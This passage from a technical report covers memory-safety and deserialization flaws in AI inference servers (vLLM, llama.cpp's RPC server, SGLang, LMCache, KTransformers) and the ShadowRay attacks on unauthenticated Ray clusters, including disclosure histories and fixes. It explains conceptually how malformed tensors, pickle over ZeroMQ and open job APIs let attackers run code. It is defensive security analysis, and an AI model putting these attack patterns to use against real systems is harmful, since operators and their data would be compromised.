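There is no public evidence that anyone has used either chain against a real system without permission. In MITRE's *vLLM leaks a heap address when PIL throws an error* (2026), CISA lists no exploitation of the vLLM flaw but considers the attack possible to automate. In late November 2026, the record had no entry from CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog. Orca Security also reported no confirmed attacks, but warned that a detailed technical description was already public.

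For Triton, CISA listed no exploitation of the out-of-bounds write in MITRE's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025) or the out-of-bounds read in MITRE's *CVE-2025-23334* (2025), and it did not consider either attack possible to automate. Wiz withheld the last step, which probably made the attack harder to copy.

CISA made these assessments within two days of each disclosure, so they are little evidence of what happened later. Attacks may also have gone unnoticed, because a failed attempt on vLLM could look like an ordinary crash caused by a damaged video, and most of the Triton attack consists of valid requests.

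## Malformed tensors in vLLM and llama.cpp

The video attack on vLLM went through a media decoder, but inference servers also have memory bugs in the code that handles tensors. Some servers accept tensors from clients or other machines, and each tensor arrives with a description of its layout. If the description is false and the server doesn't check it, the server can read or write the wrong part of its memory.

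### From a shape to a memory address

Memory is one long row of numbered bytes, so a program needs a formula to find a particular element of a table. Suppose a tensor has three rows and four columns of 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each. If the program stores the rows one after another from address *A*, and counts rows and columns from zero, the number in row *i* and column *j* starts at

*A* + 2 × (4*i* + *j*)

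The last number, in row 2 and column 3, starts 22 bytes after *A*. The whole tensor needs 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 bytes.

Programs often keep several tensors in one buffer and give each an offset, its distance from the buffer's start. For example, a 64-byte buffer might start at address 1000 and end just before 1064. A tensor with an offset of 16 then starts at 1016. Before using it, the program must establish that:

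1. The tensor doesn't start before the buffer (1016 ≥ 1000).
2. It starts before the buffer's end (1016 < 1064).
3. It fits in the space that remains (24 ≤ 1064 − 1016 = 48).

A check with these three conditions appears in GitLink's *fix(rpc): Improve input validation and error handling*, a copy of a change to llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers. The change also made the server return an error for a bad tensor. Previously, the check shut down the whole program, so anyone who could send a bad tensor could stop the server.

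The third condition uses subtraction because computers store whole numbers in a fixed number of bits, and a sum that is too large wraps round to a small number. For example, 8-bit numbers run from 0 to 255. If a buffer ends at 200 and someone declares a 120-byte tensor starting at 150, the sum of 270 wraps round to 14. Because 14 is less than 200, a check that adds the two numbers would accept the tensor. Subtracting 150 from 200 leaves 50 bytes of space, so a check that subtracts would refuse it.

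A tensor's size can also wrap around when the program calculates it. A table with 65,536 rows and 65,536 columns has 2³² elements, but in 32-bit arithmetic that count becomes zero, so the program may treat a huge tensor as empty.

Tensors that really are empty cause a different problem. An empty tensor still has an address, but a programmer might reasonably skip checking it because the tensor needs no memory. If the program then copies a 24-byte tensor into the empty one and takes the length from the source, it writes 24 bytes to an unchecked address.

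Sparse tensors need a further check. When most of a tensor's elements are zero, a program can save space by storing only the nonzero values and their positions, called indices. For example, it can store a list of eight numbers as the pairs (2, 7) and (5, 9), where position 2 holds a 7, position 5 holds a 9 and the rest are zero. To convert this to the ordinary, dense form with four bytes per number, the program reserves 32 bytes, fills them with zeros and writes each value starting at the byte numbered four times its index, so the 9 goes into bytes 20 to 23.

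If the second pair were (8, 9), the program would write the 9 into bytes 32 to 35, just past the end of the reserved memory. An index of −1 would put it just before the start. The shape, number type and amount of reserved memory would all be consistent, so the program can catch the mistake only by checking that every index is between 0 and 7.

### Prompt embeddings in vLLM

vLLM left out this check on indices in a feature that accepts tensors from users. A language model begins by turning each token of a prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding. With vLLM, a client can send the embeddings instead of the text. They form a tensor with one row per token and a fixed number of columns that depends on the model, according to vLLM's *prompt embeds*.

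The server loaded this tensor with *torch.load* in `weights_only` mode, so a client couldn't use pickle to call arbitrary functions. vLLM then checked that the object was a tensor with one of three permitted number types, and converted it to dense form. Corgea's *vLLM deserialization vulnerability leading to DoS and potential RCE*, a copy of the developers' advisory, explains that a sparse tensor with bad indices passed these checks and caused a write outside the reserved memory. The restricted mode controls which types of object a file can create, but the fault here was in the tensor's indices.

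The flaw is CVE-2025-62164. NVD's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, published on 20 November 2025, lists versions from 0.10.2 up to, but not including, 0.11.1 as affected.

PyTorch can check sparse indices, but it leaves the check off by default for speed, so vLLM's developers had to turn it on themselves. Their first advisory traces this default to PyTorch 2.8.0, while a later one, OSV's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj*, traces it to about version 2.0. Both may be right, because the first describes the behaviour of *torch.load* and the second describes PyTorch's general setting.

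The advisory identifies the line of code that makes the bad write, so the evidence for a crash and memory corruption is good. The evidence for code execution is weaker. Corgea's copy describes it only as a potential result, and Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164* also separates a "reliable crash" from potential code execution.

Still, the write gives an attacker unusual control. NVD lists the flaw partly as a "write-what-where condition", in which the attacker chooses both the data (here, the value) and its destination (set by the index). In OpenCV's palette overflow, by contrast, the extra bytes always began directly after the buffer. An attacker would still have to get around address randomization, although every affected version of vLLM leaked a heap address in its error messages.

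Red Hat scored the vulnerability 8.8 on the assumption that the attacker already has some access rights, but in its explanation Red Hat describes the vulnerable function as open to users who haven't logged in. Without that assumption, the score would be 9.8.

### Three rounds of fixes

According to OSV, the developers added an option for prompt embeddings in version 0.11.1 and left it off by default. This protected most operators, but the release did not add the missing check, so anyone who turned the feature on was still vulnerable.

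Version 0.13.0 added the check on indices. The incomplete fix did not get its own identifier, recorded in NVD's *CVE-2026-56340* (2026), until June 2026, more than five months after GitHub had reviewed the advisory. During those months, an operator who followed only CVE records could have believed that 0.11.1 had solved the problem.

NVD's analysts also judged the damage differently, counting only the loss of availability although the record mentions possible memory corruption. The same missing check therefore has a score of 8.8 under one identifier and 7.5 under the other.

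In August 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-73557* (2026), a record published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, described a way past the new check. PyTorch's setting for sparse tensors applies to the whole process, and vLLM was turning it on for each request and restoring it afterwards. Two requests at the same time could interfere with each other:

1. For request A, the server notes that the check is off and turns it on.
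2. For request B, it notes that the check is on and leaves it on.
3. It finishes loading A's tensor and restores the setting it noted for A, which is off.
4. It loads B's tensor without the check.

Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which request finishes first. According to the security tracker of the Linux distribution NixOS, the flaw affects versions from 0.20.2rc0, a test release, until 0.26.0, which fixes it. The starting point suggests that a later change introduced the flaw, rather than the original check in 0.13.0. Operators who don't need prompt embeddings can avoid all three flaws by running a version that has the option and leaving it off.

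### llama.cpp's RPC server

llama.cpp has had similar problems in a component that receives tensors from other machines. Many people run llama.cpp without knowing it, because it does the computing inside desktop programs such as Ollama, LM Studio and GPT4All. Cyera's *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* describes it as the engine behind most local use of language models. Cyera is a security company, and it doesn't give a count for that claim in its introduction.

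When a model is too big for one computer, llama.cpp can spread it over several. Each additional machine runs an optional remote procedure call (RPC) server, which lets the main machine use the additional machine's processors. A remote procedure call is a request for another program to carry out a function. By default, llama.cpp divides the weights in proportion to each device's available memory, so if the main machine has 8 gigabytes free and a second has 24, the second gets three quarters of the model.

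The main machine specifies where the RPC server puts each tensor, so the server needs bounds checks. Rohlf (2025), in *Exploring the Security of the GGML RPC Server*, found that the server had no authentication or sandboxing and that it identified buffers to clients by their memory addresses. Anyone who connected could therefore request the kind of information that address randomization is meant to hide. Rohlf wrote a fix that replaced some of these addresses with random identifiers, but warned that other leaks remained.

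llama.cpp's maintainers don't claim that the server is safe. llama.cpp's *README.md* calls it a proof of concept, "fragile and insecure", and tells operators never to run it on an open network or in a sensitive environment. Users have to include the server when they build the program, and it listens only to its own machine unless they specify another address. But anyone who wants to share a model between computers has to change that setting.

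### A copy to an empty tensor

On 26 November 2026, the security company VulnCheck disclosed CVE-2026-137567, an out-of-bounds write in llama.cpp's RPC server. Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, reports that the server skipped its bounds check when a client asked it to copy data into a tensor with no elements. The copy could then land outside the buffer. Copying zero bytes would have been harmless, so the server must have taken the copy's length from somewhere other than the empty tensor, presumably the source.

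ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026), which reproduces NVD's description, adds that the attacker could first request the buffer's address from the server and then choose a write destination below it. The server was still giving clients buffer addresses sixteen months after Rohlf's warning.

The flaw affects builds b11450 to b12657. Build b12658, released on 24 November, fixes it. Someone who runs llama.cpp on a single machine and has never started the RPC server is not at risk from it. Faisal rates its severity at 9.8 and ThreatRoundup at 9.3, probably because they use different versions of CVSS.

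According to the public description, an attacker without a login can crash the server, write to arbitrary heap addresses and run code. Code execution is more plausible here than in vLLM because the server supplies the addresses. Faisal found no reports of exploitation and no public proof of concept, so outsiders can't yet check the claim.

### Earlier flaws in the same server

The server had made similar mistakes before, and three of the four flaws below involve a zero that the programmers had not handled properly.

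| Flaw | What the server mishandled | Reported effect | Fixed build |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-42479 | A memory address supplied by the client | Writes to arbitrary addresses | b3561 |
| Division by zero | A number format with a block size of 0 | Crash | b8464 |
| CVE-2026-34159 | A tensor with 0 in its buffer field | Reads and writes anywhere in the process's memory, leading to code execution | b8492 |
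| CVE-2026-137567 | A destination with 0 elements | Crash, writes to the heap and possible code execution | b12658 |

INCIBE's *CVE-2024-42479* (2024) describes the first and simplest bug, in which a server didn't check the location a client gave for a tensor's data. The record reports an arbitrary write but doesn't mention code execution, though its severity score of 9.8 implies a complete loss of control.

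The division by zero happens when llama.cpp calculates how much memory a row of compressed weights needs. It stores the weights in blocks, so the calculation divides by the block size. If a format packs 32 numbers into 18 bytes, a row of 4,096 numbers takes 4,096 ÷ 32 × 18 = 2,304 bytes. Some obsolete formats had a block size of zero, and NewReleases' *github ggml-org/llama.cpp b8464* reports that a message using one of them crashed the server. This flaw only stops the program, because the division fails before the server accesses the tensor's data.

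NVD's *CVE-2026-34159 Detail* describes the closest precedent, in which the server skipped all its bounds checks if the client sent a zero in place of the buffer's identifier. It states that an attacker could run code by combining the reads and writes with the leaked addresses, which is a firmer claim than the November description makes.

The server's defects lasted partly because few people were testing it. Rohlf noticed that the existing fuzzers for llama.cpp didn't cover the server, so he built one that fed altered messages into its main loop. The server crashed almost at once, first on commands sent in the wrong order and then on messages that declared enormous sizes. An attacker couldn't have turned these crashes into anything worse, but they kept stopping the fuzzer before it reached the deeper code, where Rohlf thought more serious bugs were likely.

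By July 2025, the maintainers had also paused security advisories for the RPC server until they had more confidence in it. llama.cpp's *Security Policy* still excludes problems caused by ignoring its safety advice, which includes not using the RPC server on an untrusted network. This fairly describes an experimental feature maintained by volunteers, but it also means that operators may learn about serious flaws only from outside companies, as they did in November. Faisal cites an analysis that counted three critical flaws in the component in about five weeks.

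At least one known weakness has no fix in Debian's packages. Debian's *CVE-2026-86317* lists a reachable assertion in the RPC server, meaning that a remote client can make a built-in check fail and stop the program. The safe configuration is to leave the server off or run it only on an isolated network where every machine is trusted.

### Flaws in reading GGUF files

An attacker can also put a false tensor description in a model file. llama.cpp loads models from GGUF files, which contain weights and can also contain a malicious chat template. llama.cpp must read the declared tensor sizes and positions before loading anything, so the same checks matter even on a computer with no network connection.

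In May 2026, a post on a mailing list archived by Openwall (2026) reported several places where GGUF code did not adequately limit values in a file. The post is weak evidence on its own because its writer published the findings on the day of the audit, leaving the maintainers no time to confirm them. Under their policy, the maintainers ask for at least 90 days.

In August, Cyera published better-documented research on ten vulnerabilities in llama.cpp. *DEF CON 34* (Underhill, 2026), a report from the hacking conference of that name, describes critical memory-safety flaws among them. llama.cpp's maintainers advise people to run untrusted models in a container or virtual machine, and to compare a downloaded file's hash, a short value computed from its contents, with a known good one. A matching hash rules out tampering in transit, but it doesn't protect users if the original file was malicious.

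## The same unsafe message socket in Llama Stack, vLLM, SGLang and others

llama.cpp's RPC server trusted false descriptions of tensors from other machines. Several inference servers had a simpler flaw in their internal traffic: they passed incoming messages to pickle, so anyone who could deliver a single message could run code. The security company Oligo Security found the flaw in projects from Meta, NVIDIA, Microsoft and others, and named the pattern ShadowMQ.

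### Why one model needs several processes

A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes 140 gigabytes, too much for a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Tensor parallelism solves this by dividing each layer between GPUs. Most of a layer's work consists of multiplying a list of numbers *x* by a table of weights *W*. If one GPU holds the left half of the table, *W₁*, and another holds the right half, *W₂*, then

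*xW* = [*xW₁*, *xW₂*]

For example, suppose *x* is (1, 2) and the table's columns are (3, 4) and (5, 6). One GPU calculates 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11, and the other calculates 1 × 5 + 2 × 6 = 17. The software then joins the results into (11, 17).

Operators also divide the work by stage. One machine may turn images into numbers and send them to another that runs the language model. In disaggregated prefilling, some machines process the prompt and pass their intermediate results to others that generate the answer.

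The processes therefore need to coordinate, for example by sending each other short messages to start request 7 or free the memory it used. Many projects send these messages with ZeroMQ, an open-source messaging library.

### How a received message reaches pickle

A program that uses ZeroMQ opens a socket, which is its end of a connection. Developers choose the socket's type to suit the traffic. A publishing socket sends a copy of each message to every subscriber, and a pull socket collects messages from many senders. ZeroMQ delivers each message as bytes, which the receiving program has to interpret. ZeroMQ doesn't check who sent a message unless developers turn on its security features.

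ZeroMQ's Python package has two functions that convert Python objects to bytes and back. A scheduler can pass `{"action": "start", "request": 7}` to *send_pyobj*, and a worker gets the same dictionary from *recv_pyobj*. The receiving function reads the bytes from the socket and passes them directly to pickle, which will call any function named in the message.

LMDeploy, another inference server, checked that each message was of the expected type, but VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* points out that the check ran only after pickle had rebuilt the object, which is too late to stop an attack.

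### Listening on every network interface

A machine usually has several network interfaces, each with its own address. A program that accepts connections chooses which of them to listen on.

| Listening address | Who can connect, if no firewall intervenes |
|---|---|
| 127.0.0.1 (localhost) | Programs on the same machine |
| A private address, such as 10.0.0.5 | Machines that can reach that private network |
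| 0.0.0.0 or * | Anyone who can reach any of the machine's addresses |

Listening on every network interface is convenient for developers because it works on any network without configuration. But if the host has a public address and no firewall, a socket meant for a neighbouring GPU machine also accepts messages from the internet.

Some operators could not avoid this. SGLang's multimodal generation mode, which produces images and video, started a message broker that listened on every network interface. Orca Security found that SGLang had a setting for the broker's address but ignored it. vLLM had the same problem in its connection to Mooncake, a system that moves intermediate results between machines. According to Corgea's *vLLM Allows Remote Code Execution via Mooncake Integration*, operators could not limit the sockets to a private network.

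In the vLLM service that listened on all network interfaces because of PyTorch, the private address the operator set affected only outgoing connections. According to OSV, PyTorch's developers told the people who reported this that the behaviour was intentional, so vLLM's developers added a workaround.

The vLLM flaw that Oligo reported, CVE-2025-30165, did not depend on a listening socket. In a deployment across several hosts, the secondary hosts connect to the primary one and unpickle what it sends. An attacker therefore has to control the primary host first, or redirect traffic inside the network. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026) reflects this in its CVSS score by assuming an attacker on a nearby network who already has some access. Each assumption lowers one factor in the formula from 0.85 to 0.62, so the ease of the attack contributes

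8.22 × 0.62 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 ≈ 2.07

Adding 5.87 for the damage gives 7.94, which rounds up to 8.0. The SGLang broker flaw scored 9.8 with the same damage.

### Copied code and similar code

Oligo's researchers first noticed *recv_pyobj* in 2024 in Meta's Llama Stack, a toolkit for building applications on Llama models. They then looked for the same pattern in other projects and concluded that developers had spread it by copying files, sometimes line for line. Their evidence of copying varies a lot between projects.

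| Project | CVE | Evidence of copying | Repair reported by Oligo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | CVE-2024-50050 | None | JSON in place of pickle |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | SGLang's developers adapted its code | New engine by default |
| TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA) | CVE-2025-23254 | Nearly identical pattern | Message authentication |
| Modular Max | CVE-2025-60455 | Oligo says its logic came from vLLM and SGLang | msgpack in place of pickle |
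| SGLang | None at the time | File begins "Adapted from vLLM" | Incomplete |
| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft) | None at the time | None | None |

SGLang's borrowing from vLLM is well documented because its developers credited vLLM at the top of the vulnerable file. For Modular Max, Oligo describes borrowing but doesn't quote any code. The resemblance in TensorRT-LLM could easily have another cause. *recv_pyobj* is the shortest way to receive a Python object over ZeroMQ, so programmers who had never seen each other's work could have made the same mistake.

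vLLM's own history makes independent repetition more plausible. After its developers had published the Mooncake flaw, russellb (2025), in *Remote Code Execution via Mooncake Integration*, disclosed a similar one on 29 April 2025 in another part of the same integration, this time involving *recv_pyobj*. Version 0.8.5 fixed it.

When a fix comes out, the maintainers of a project that copied the vulnerable file can look up the original and apply the same repair. If two projects merely resemble each other, someone has to search each codebase separately, and users won't learn from a CVE in one project that the other is also vulnerable.

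### What each repair prevents

Meta's developers chose JSON, which can represent text, numbers, true and false, empty values, lists and dictionaries. Like safetensors, it has no instruction for calling a function. But it has no type for tensors or for a program's own classes, so developers have to write code to convert them.

msgpack is a more compact binary format with similar basic types. It also lets developers define extension types and write their own code to decode them. The format is therefore only as safe as that code, and an extension that calls pickle brings back the original flaw.

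A fallback to pickle can also leave the unsafe loader reachable. While SGLang's broker flaw had no official fix, Christopher Cullen of the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) wrote a patch that tried msgpack first and used pickle if that failed. Orca noted that pickle data would fail to parse as msgpack and so would still reach the unsafe loader. The patch also restricted the broker to localhost, which would have stopped attacks from other machines.

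NVIDIA's developers kept pickle and added a hash-based message authentication code (HMAC). The sender and receiver share a secret key *K*, and the sender attaches a tag to each message *m*:

HMAC(*K*, *m*) = H((*K* ⊕ *opad*) ∥ H((*K* ⊕ *ipad*) ∥ *m*))

H is a hash function, *opad* and *ipad* are fixed constants, ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, and ∥ joins them end to end. The receiver recalculates the tag and discards the message if the two tags differ. As long as this check happens before unpickling, an attacker without the key can't get a message through to pickle. With a 256-bit tag, the chance of guessing correctly is one in 2²⁵⁶, or about one in 10⁷⁷.

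If the key leaks, an attacker can attach a valid tag to any pickle. In a discussion among SGLang's developers, one reviewer believed that TensorRT-LLM creates the key when the server starts and gives it to the participating machines in an environment variable. If so, an attacker who takes over one of those machines, or finds a bug that reveals its environment variables, could run code on the others. Plain JSON has no such key to steal, but it doesn't identify the sender, so a stranger could still send a well-formed message that cancels request 7. To prevent both code execution and forged messages, a project can authenticate its JSON messages.

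Oligo describes the vLLM flaw as fixed because vLLM replaced its old engine, V0, with a new one, V1. vLLM's maintainers, however, wrote that they had "decided not to fix this issue" because the repair would have been invasive and V0 had been off by default since version 0.8.0. Most users became safe without doing anything, but anyone who turned V0 back on to run a model across several hosts still had the flaw. OSV lists 0.10.0 as the first fixed version.

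### The choice between filtering, msgpack and signing in SGLang

SGLang's developers weighed these options in public in March 2026. *fix(security): replace unsafe pickle.loads with SafeUnpickler for CVE-2026-3989* (zwang86, 2026) proposed a smaller change, keeping pickle but filtering the functions and classes that a message could import. The filter added only about 300 to 500 nanoseconds to loading, whatever the message's size. A typical 393-byte message took 2,139 nanoseconds to load instead of 1,746.

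The reviewer kpham-sgl objected that attackers could get around the filter however carefully the developers adjusted its lists. As a replacement, kpham-sgl preferred HMAC because it would also protect other calls to *send_pyobj* and *recv_pyobj* without rewriting every message. zwang86 preferred msgpack because it removes the ability to run code, whereas HMAC would require the project to create, distribute and replace keys. However, some messages contained PyTorch tensors, which msgpack can't store directly.

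zwang86 kept the filter only for a script that replays saved crash records, where an attacker would have to persuade someone to open a malicious file. The network flaws needed separate changes. kpham-sgl's objection proved correct in July, when CERT/CC reported that SGLang's filter could be bypassed in another part of the program because its denylist was incomplete.

### SGLang and Sarathi-Serve after Oligo's report

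SGLang's developers added the vulnerable broker on 5 November 2025, six months after Oligo disclosed the vLLM flaw. Igor Stepansky of Orca found the broker's flaw on 4 February 2026, along with a similar one in the feature that encodes images on separate machines. Orca counted more than 20 places in SGLang's code that used pickle to load data, so fixing these two left many others to check.

Stepansky reported the flaws to the maintainers the same day, but neither he nor CERT/CC got an answer before the details became public in March. At least one other group, Antiproof, had found the broker flaw by then, and its *Three RCEs in SGLang* records a report to the maintainers on 10 March, a day before Orca's publication. The developers instead responded to the flaws in the public discussion of zwang86's change, where Cullen eventually asked for someone to contact. CERT/CC lists version 0.5.10 as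 fixing the two network flaws and the one in the replay script.

CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) described another unsafe message socket in May, again in the multimodal generation mode. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) described one more on 16 July, in an optional feature. MITRE's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026) lists the July flaw as affecting versions up to 0.5.14. Both flaws let attackers run code remotely without logging in, and neither had a patch when CERT/CC published it.

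By 30 July, the maintainers had begun moving internal messages to msgpack, but pickle was still the default. CERT/CC advises operators to keep SGLang's interfaces off untrusted networks, disable unused functions and set `SGLANG_USE_PICKLE_IPC` to false. That setting applies to messages between processes, so it doesn't replace a firewall. Upgrading alone isn't a reliable defence, because OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111391* (2026) lists a separate code injection flaw in versions 0.5.10 to 0.5.22, the last of which was available by mid-October.

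Sarathi-Serve, a research framework from Microsoft, had no fix when Oligo published its findings. Anyone who still uses it should run it only on an isolated network where they trust every machine.

### New cases in 2026

KTransformers, which runs large models on a combination of CPUs and GPUs, has two CVE records for what is probably the same flaw. OSV's *CVE-2026-26210* (2026), published in April, describes a scheduler that listened on every network interface and unpickled messages from anyone, in versions up to 0.5.3. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-63767 (GCVE-0-2026-63767)* (2026), from July, describes the same kind of scheduler socket but lists versions up to 0.6.3 as affected and identifies a code change that fixes it. Someone who read only the April record could have upgraded to a version that was still vulnerable. In July, CISA listed no exploitation but judged that an attacker could automate the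 attack.

In September, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-90919* (2026) listed a critical deserialization flaw in LightLLM, another inference server.

The October flaw was in LMCache, which saves intermediate results so that servers such as vLLM don't have to calculate them again. LMCache can run as a separate process that several workers share. Its messages used msgpack rather than pickle, but one extension type still contained a pickle. According to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026), the server unpacked the pickle while still reading the message's arguments, before checking the message's type.

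JFrog disclosed the flaw, CVE-2026-105192, on 7 October, when no fix existed. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) reported nine days later that version 0.5.6 fixes it. The developers removed pickle, and the software now accepts only listed types of data. They also changed the example deployments to listen on localhost and stopped running the official containers as root, which limits the damage if someone finds another flaw. The flaw affects versions 0.3.9 to 0.5.5 and the test releases of 0.5.6.

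A GitHub user filed six other reports about LMCache on 6 October, alleging, among other things, that strangers could read other customers' cached data. The maintainers had not confirmed any of the reports when The Hacker News wrote about them.

### Whether these channels are really private

Maintainers often answer that nobody should expose these sockets. ShangmingCai, who reviewed zwang86's change, thought that inference servers typically run on guarded data-centre networks and that the flaws were less severe than their CVE records suggested. vLLM's maintainers advised users of the old engine to secure their network, and Ray's developers similarly assume that clusters run on protected networks.

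A severity score of 9.8 describes a server that has the vulnerable feature turned on and that the attacker can reach, and many servers don't meet both conditions. An ordinary SGLang server for text models doesn't start the broker that Orca studied. Modular Max was vulnerable only with an experimental option turned on, according to GitLab's *Modular Max Serve has Unsafe Deserialization vulnerability*, and LMCache doesn't open a network port when it runs inside a single vLLM process. Orca knew of no attacks on the SGLang flaws when it disclosed them.

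The software's defaults, however, often contradict the advice. SGLang's *Environment Variables* gives 0.0.0.0 as the default host address. LMCache had a safe default, but its example for Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many machines, configured the server to listen on every interface. Operators who copied the example, perhaps without knowing the socket existed, exposed it to every network that could reach the machine.

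Oligo, which sells a product that detects this kind of attack, found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets on the public internet, some of which clearly belonged to inference servers in production. Not all of these sockets are necessarily vulnerable, because many unrelated programs use ZeroMQ and a socket may carry data in a safe format. Still, the finding is direct evidence that some operators don't keep these channels private.

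Securing the network protects only against outsiders. vLLM's maintainers acknowledged that an attacker who had taken over the primary host could use CVE-2025-30165 to take over the rest of the deployment. A bug in an image decoder on that host could therefore let an attacker take over every GPU machine connected to it.

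## Attacks on Ray clusters, 2023 to 2026

Ray's developers, like the maintainers of several inference servers, expect operators to keep the software on a private network. Some operators have left Ray open to the internet, and attackers have been running programs on those operators' machines since at least September 2023. Ray is designed to run programs it receives over the network, so these attackers didn't need a crafted file or a memory bug.

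### How Ray runs a job

In a Ray cluster, a head node coordinates the work, and worker nodes provide processors and memory. Developers use Ray to train and serve models that are too large for one machine. According to Oligo Security, Anyscale, which maintains Ray, names Uber, Amazon and OpenAI among Ray's users.

Users can monitor the cluster on a web page called the dashboard. The service that runs the dashboard also provides the Jobs API, through which people and programs submit work. Each job includes the command that starts it, and Ray runs that command with the same permissions as its own process. The program can then use Ray to run further tasks on the other machines.

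Before version 2.52.0, Ray had no built-in authentication for this interface. Anyone who could reach the dashboard could therefore run any program on the cluster and read any models, data and credentials that its processes could read. Oligo found that many of the clusters it examined ran as root.

### The dispute over CVE-2023-48022

In late 2023, Bishop Fox, Protect AI and Sierra Haex reported five flaws in Ray. Anyscale fixed four of them. The fifth, CVE-2023-48022, was that Ray accepted jobs without authentication, which Anyscale declined to call a vulnerability or a bug.

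In *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), Anyscale argues that Ray is designed to provide "arbitrary remote code execution (RCE) as-a-service", so a person who can submit jobs gains nothing from a bug that runs code. For example, one of the fixed flaws let a malformed web address run code through the dashboard, but anyone able to send that address could already have done the same by submitting an ordinary job.

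In Anyscale's view, the security boundary surrounds the whole cluster, and the operator has to keep untrusted machines outside it. Anyscale also worried that operators might rely on a login and neglect their networks, so the login would offer only "the facade of security". This argument is serious because a login would keep strangers out but wouldn't stop a legitimate user from running harmful code, so operators would need to isolate the cluster anyway.

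The case against Anyscale rests on how people install Ray. Oligo found that an official guide to running Ray on Kubernetes, along with many ready-made deployment templates, made the dashboard listen on every network interface. Industry experts Oligo consulted had not heard of the Jobs API. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) describes the resulting exposure as a predictable consequence of software that assumes a trusted network and leaves the operator to supply one. Without authentication, a single mistake in a firewall rule can let attackers take over the whole cluster.

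Anyscale's practice also weakens its argument about false security. Saglam (2025) reports in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* that the company's commercial service already used similar authentication.

Vulnerability databases have not settled the question. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023) marks the flaw "Disputed" and includes Anyscale's position in the description. Under CVE programme rules, that label doesn't decide who is right, but many scanners ignore disputed entries. Google's OSV database had no entry for the flaw when Oligo looked in early 2024. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) now scores it 9.8, and OSV's *GHSA-6wgj-66m2-xxp2* (2023) records that GitHub's reviewers approved a critical rating in September 2025.

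Some suppliers build the protected network that Anyscale's model calls for, so that data scientists don't each have to configure a firewall. Red Hat's OpenShift AI platform, for example, automatically isolates each Ray cluster and requires machines to prove their identity to each other with certificates.

### Authentication since version 2.52.0

Anyscale promised in November 2023 to add authentication to Ray as an extra layer of defence. It did so in version 2.52.0, released on 26 November 2025. The cluster and its users share a secret string, called a token, and Ray rejects requests that don't include it.

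Saglam's announcement said that the feature would ship as an "opt-out", meaning on unless someone disabled it, but it was off by default. VulnCheck assigned a second identifier, CVE-2025-34351, to this default, and OSV's *GHSA-gx77-xgc2-4888* (2025) rated it 9.3. The identifier lasted less than a week. According to CIRCL's *CVE-2025-34351 (GCVE-0-2025-34351)* (2025), the CVE programme's dispute process found no valid vulnerability under the vendor's security model and a conflict with the older entry. The programme thus accepted Anyscale's reasoning for the new identifier but kept the old one, which describes much the same behaviour.

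The default has since been changing in stages, according to Ray's documentation on tokens.

| Ray version | Token authentication |
|---|---|
| Before 2.52.0 | Not available |
| 2.52.0 | Available, off by default |
| 2.59 | On for a local cluster that a Python program starts; on for a head node started from the command line only if a token already exists |
| 2.61 | On for every cluster unless the operator turns it off |

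In version 2.59, clusters of several machines, which are the most valuable to attackers, can still run unprotected. If an operator starts a head node from the command line without having created a token, Ray prints a warning but starts anyway. From version 2.61, Ray does not start the head node in that case.

Ray stores its tokens as plain text, they don't expire, and anyone who can watch an unencrypted connection can copy them. All the machines in a cluster use the same token, so an intruder who takes over one can probably submit jobs to the rest. The developers still tell operators to keep clusters off the open internet.

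### The first ShadowRay campaign

In March 2024, Oligo reported attacks on exposed Ray clusters and named them ShadowRay. Its researchers could see many of the commands the intruders had run because Ray's dashboard keeps a history of jobs.

The oldest remote shell in those histories dates from 5 September 2023, twelve weeks before the CVE record appeared. The attackers evidently didn't need the record to learn that Ray runs jobs for anyone, since the documentation described how to submit them. To find clusters that would run their jobs, they submitted a small test job that made the machine look up an internet address they monitored. Each lookup identified a machine that had run the job.

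The attackers then installed programs that used the victims' processors and electricity to mine cryptocurrency for money. One attacker's account ranked 148th of 3,216 in a mining pool, a group of miners who share their earnings. Oligo also found open remote shells and attempts to gain root access on machines where Ray ran with fewer rights.

The evidence of stolen credentials is more mixed. The job histories show that attackers read files of password hashes, the scrambled form in which Linux stores passwords. Oligo also found database passwords, private login keys and tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Stripe and Slack on compromised machines. The attackers could have taken all of these, but their presence on the machines doesn't prove that anyone copied them. Oligo also warned that attackers could have altered models during training, but this doesn't prove that they did.

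Oligo estimated that the affected machines might be worth almost a billion dollars. It based this on the clusters it had seen in a few weeks and on cloud rental prices, which reached $858,480 a year for one machine. At that price, a billion dollars would rent

1,000,000,000 ÷ 858,480 ≈ 1,165

machines for a year. The estimate therefore describes what it would cost to rent a large amount of hardware, and the attackers' earnings were probably a small fraction of it.

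Oligo concluded that the same attackers had targeted the compromised clusters, because the clusters shared patterns. It thought these attackers probably belonged to an established group, given the scale of the attacks and the chain of events. MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack campaigns, dates the activity from September 2023 to March 2024. It relies on Oligo for both dates, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

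### The campaign of November 2025

On 18 November 2025, Oligo reported a second campaign. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, attribute it to different attackers, who used the name IronErn440. Like the earlier attackers, they got in by submitting jobs without authentication. They wanted large machines, so they skipped those with fewer than four processors and later raised the minimum to eight. When a job failed, Ray's logs displayed the error, which Lumelsky and Elbaz think helped the attackers correct their code.

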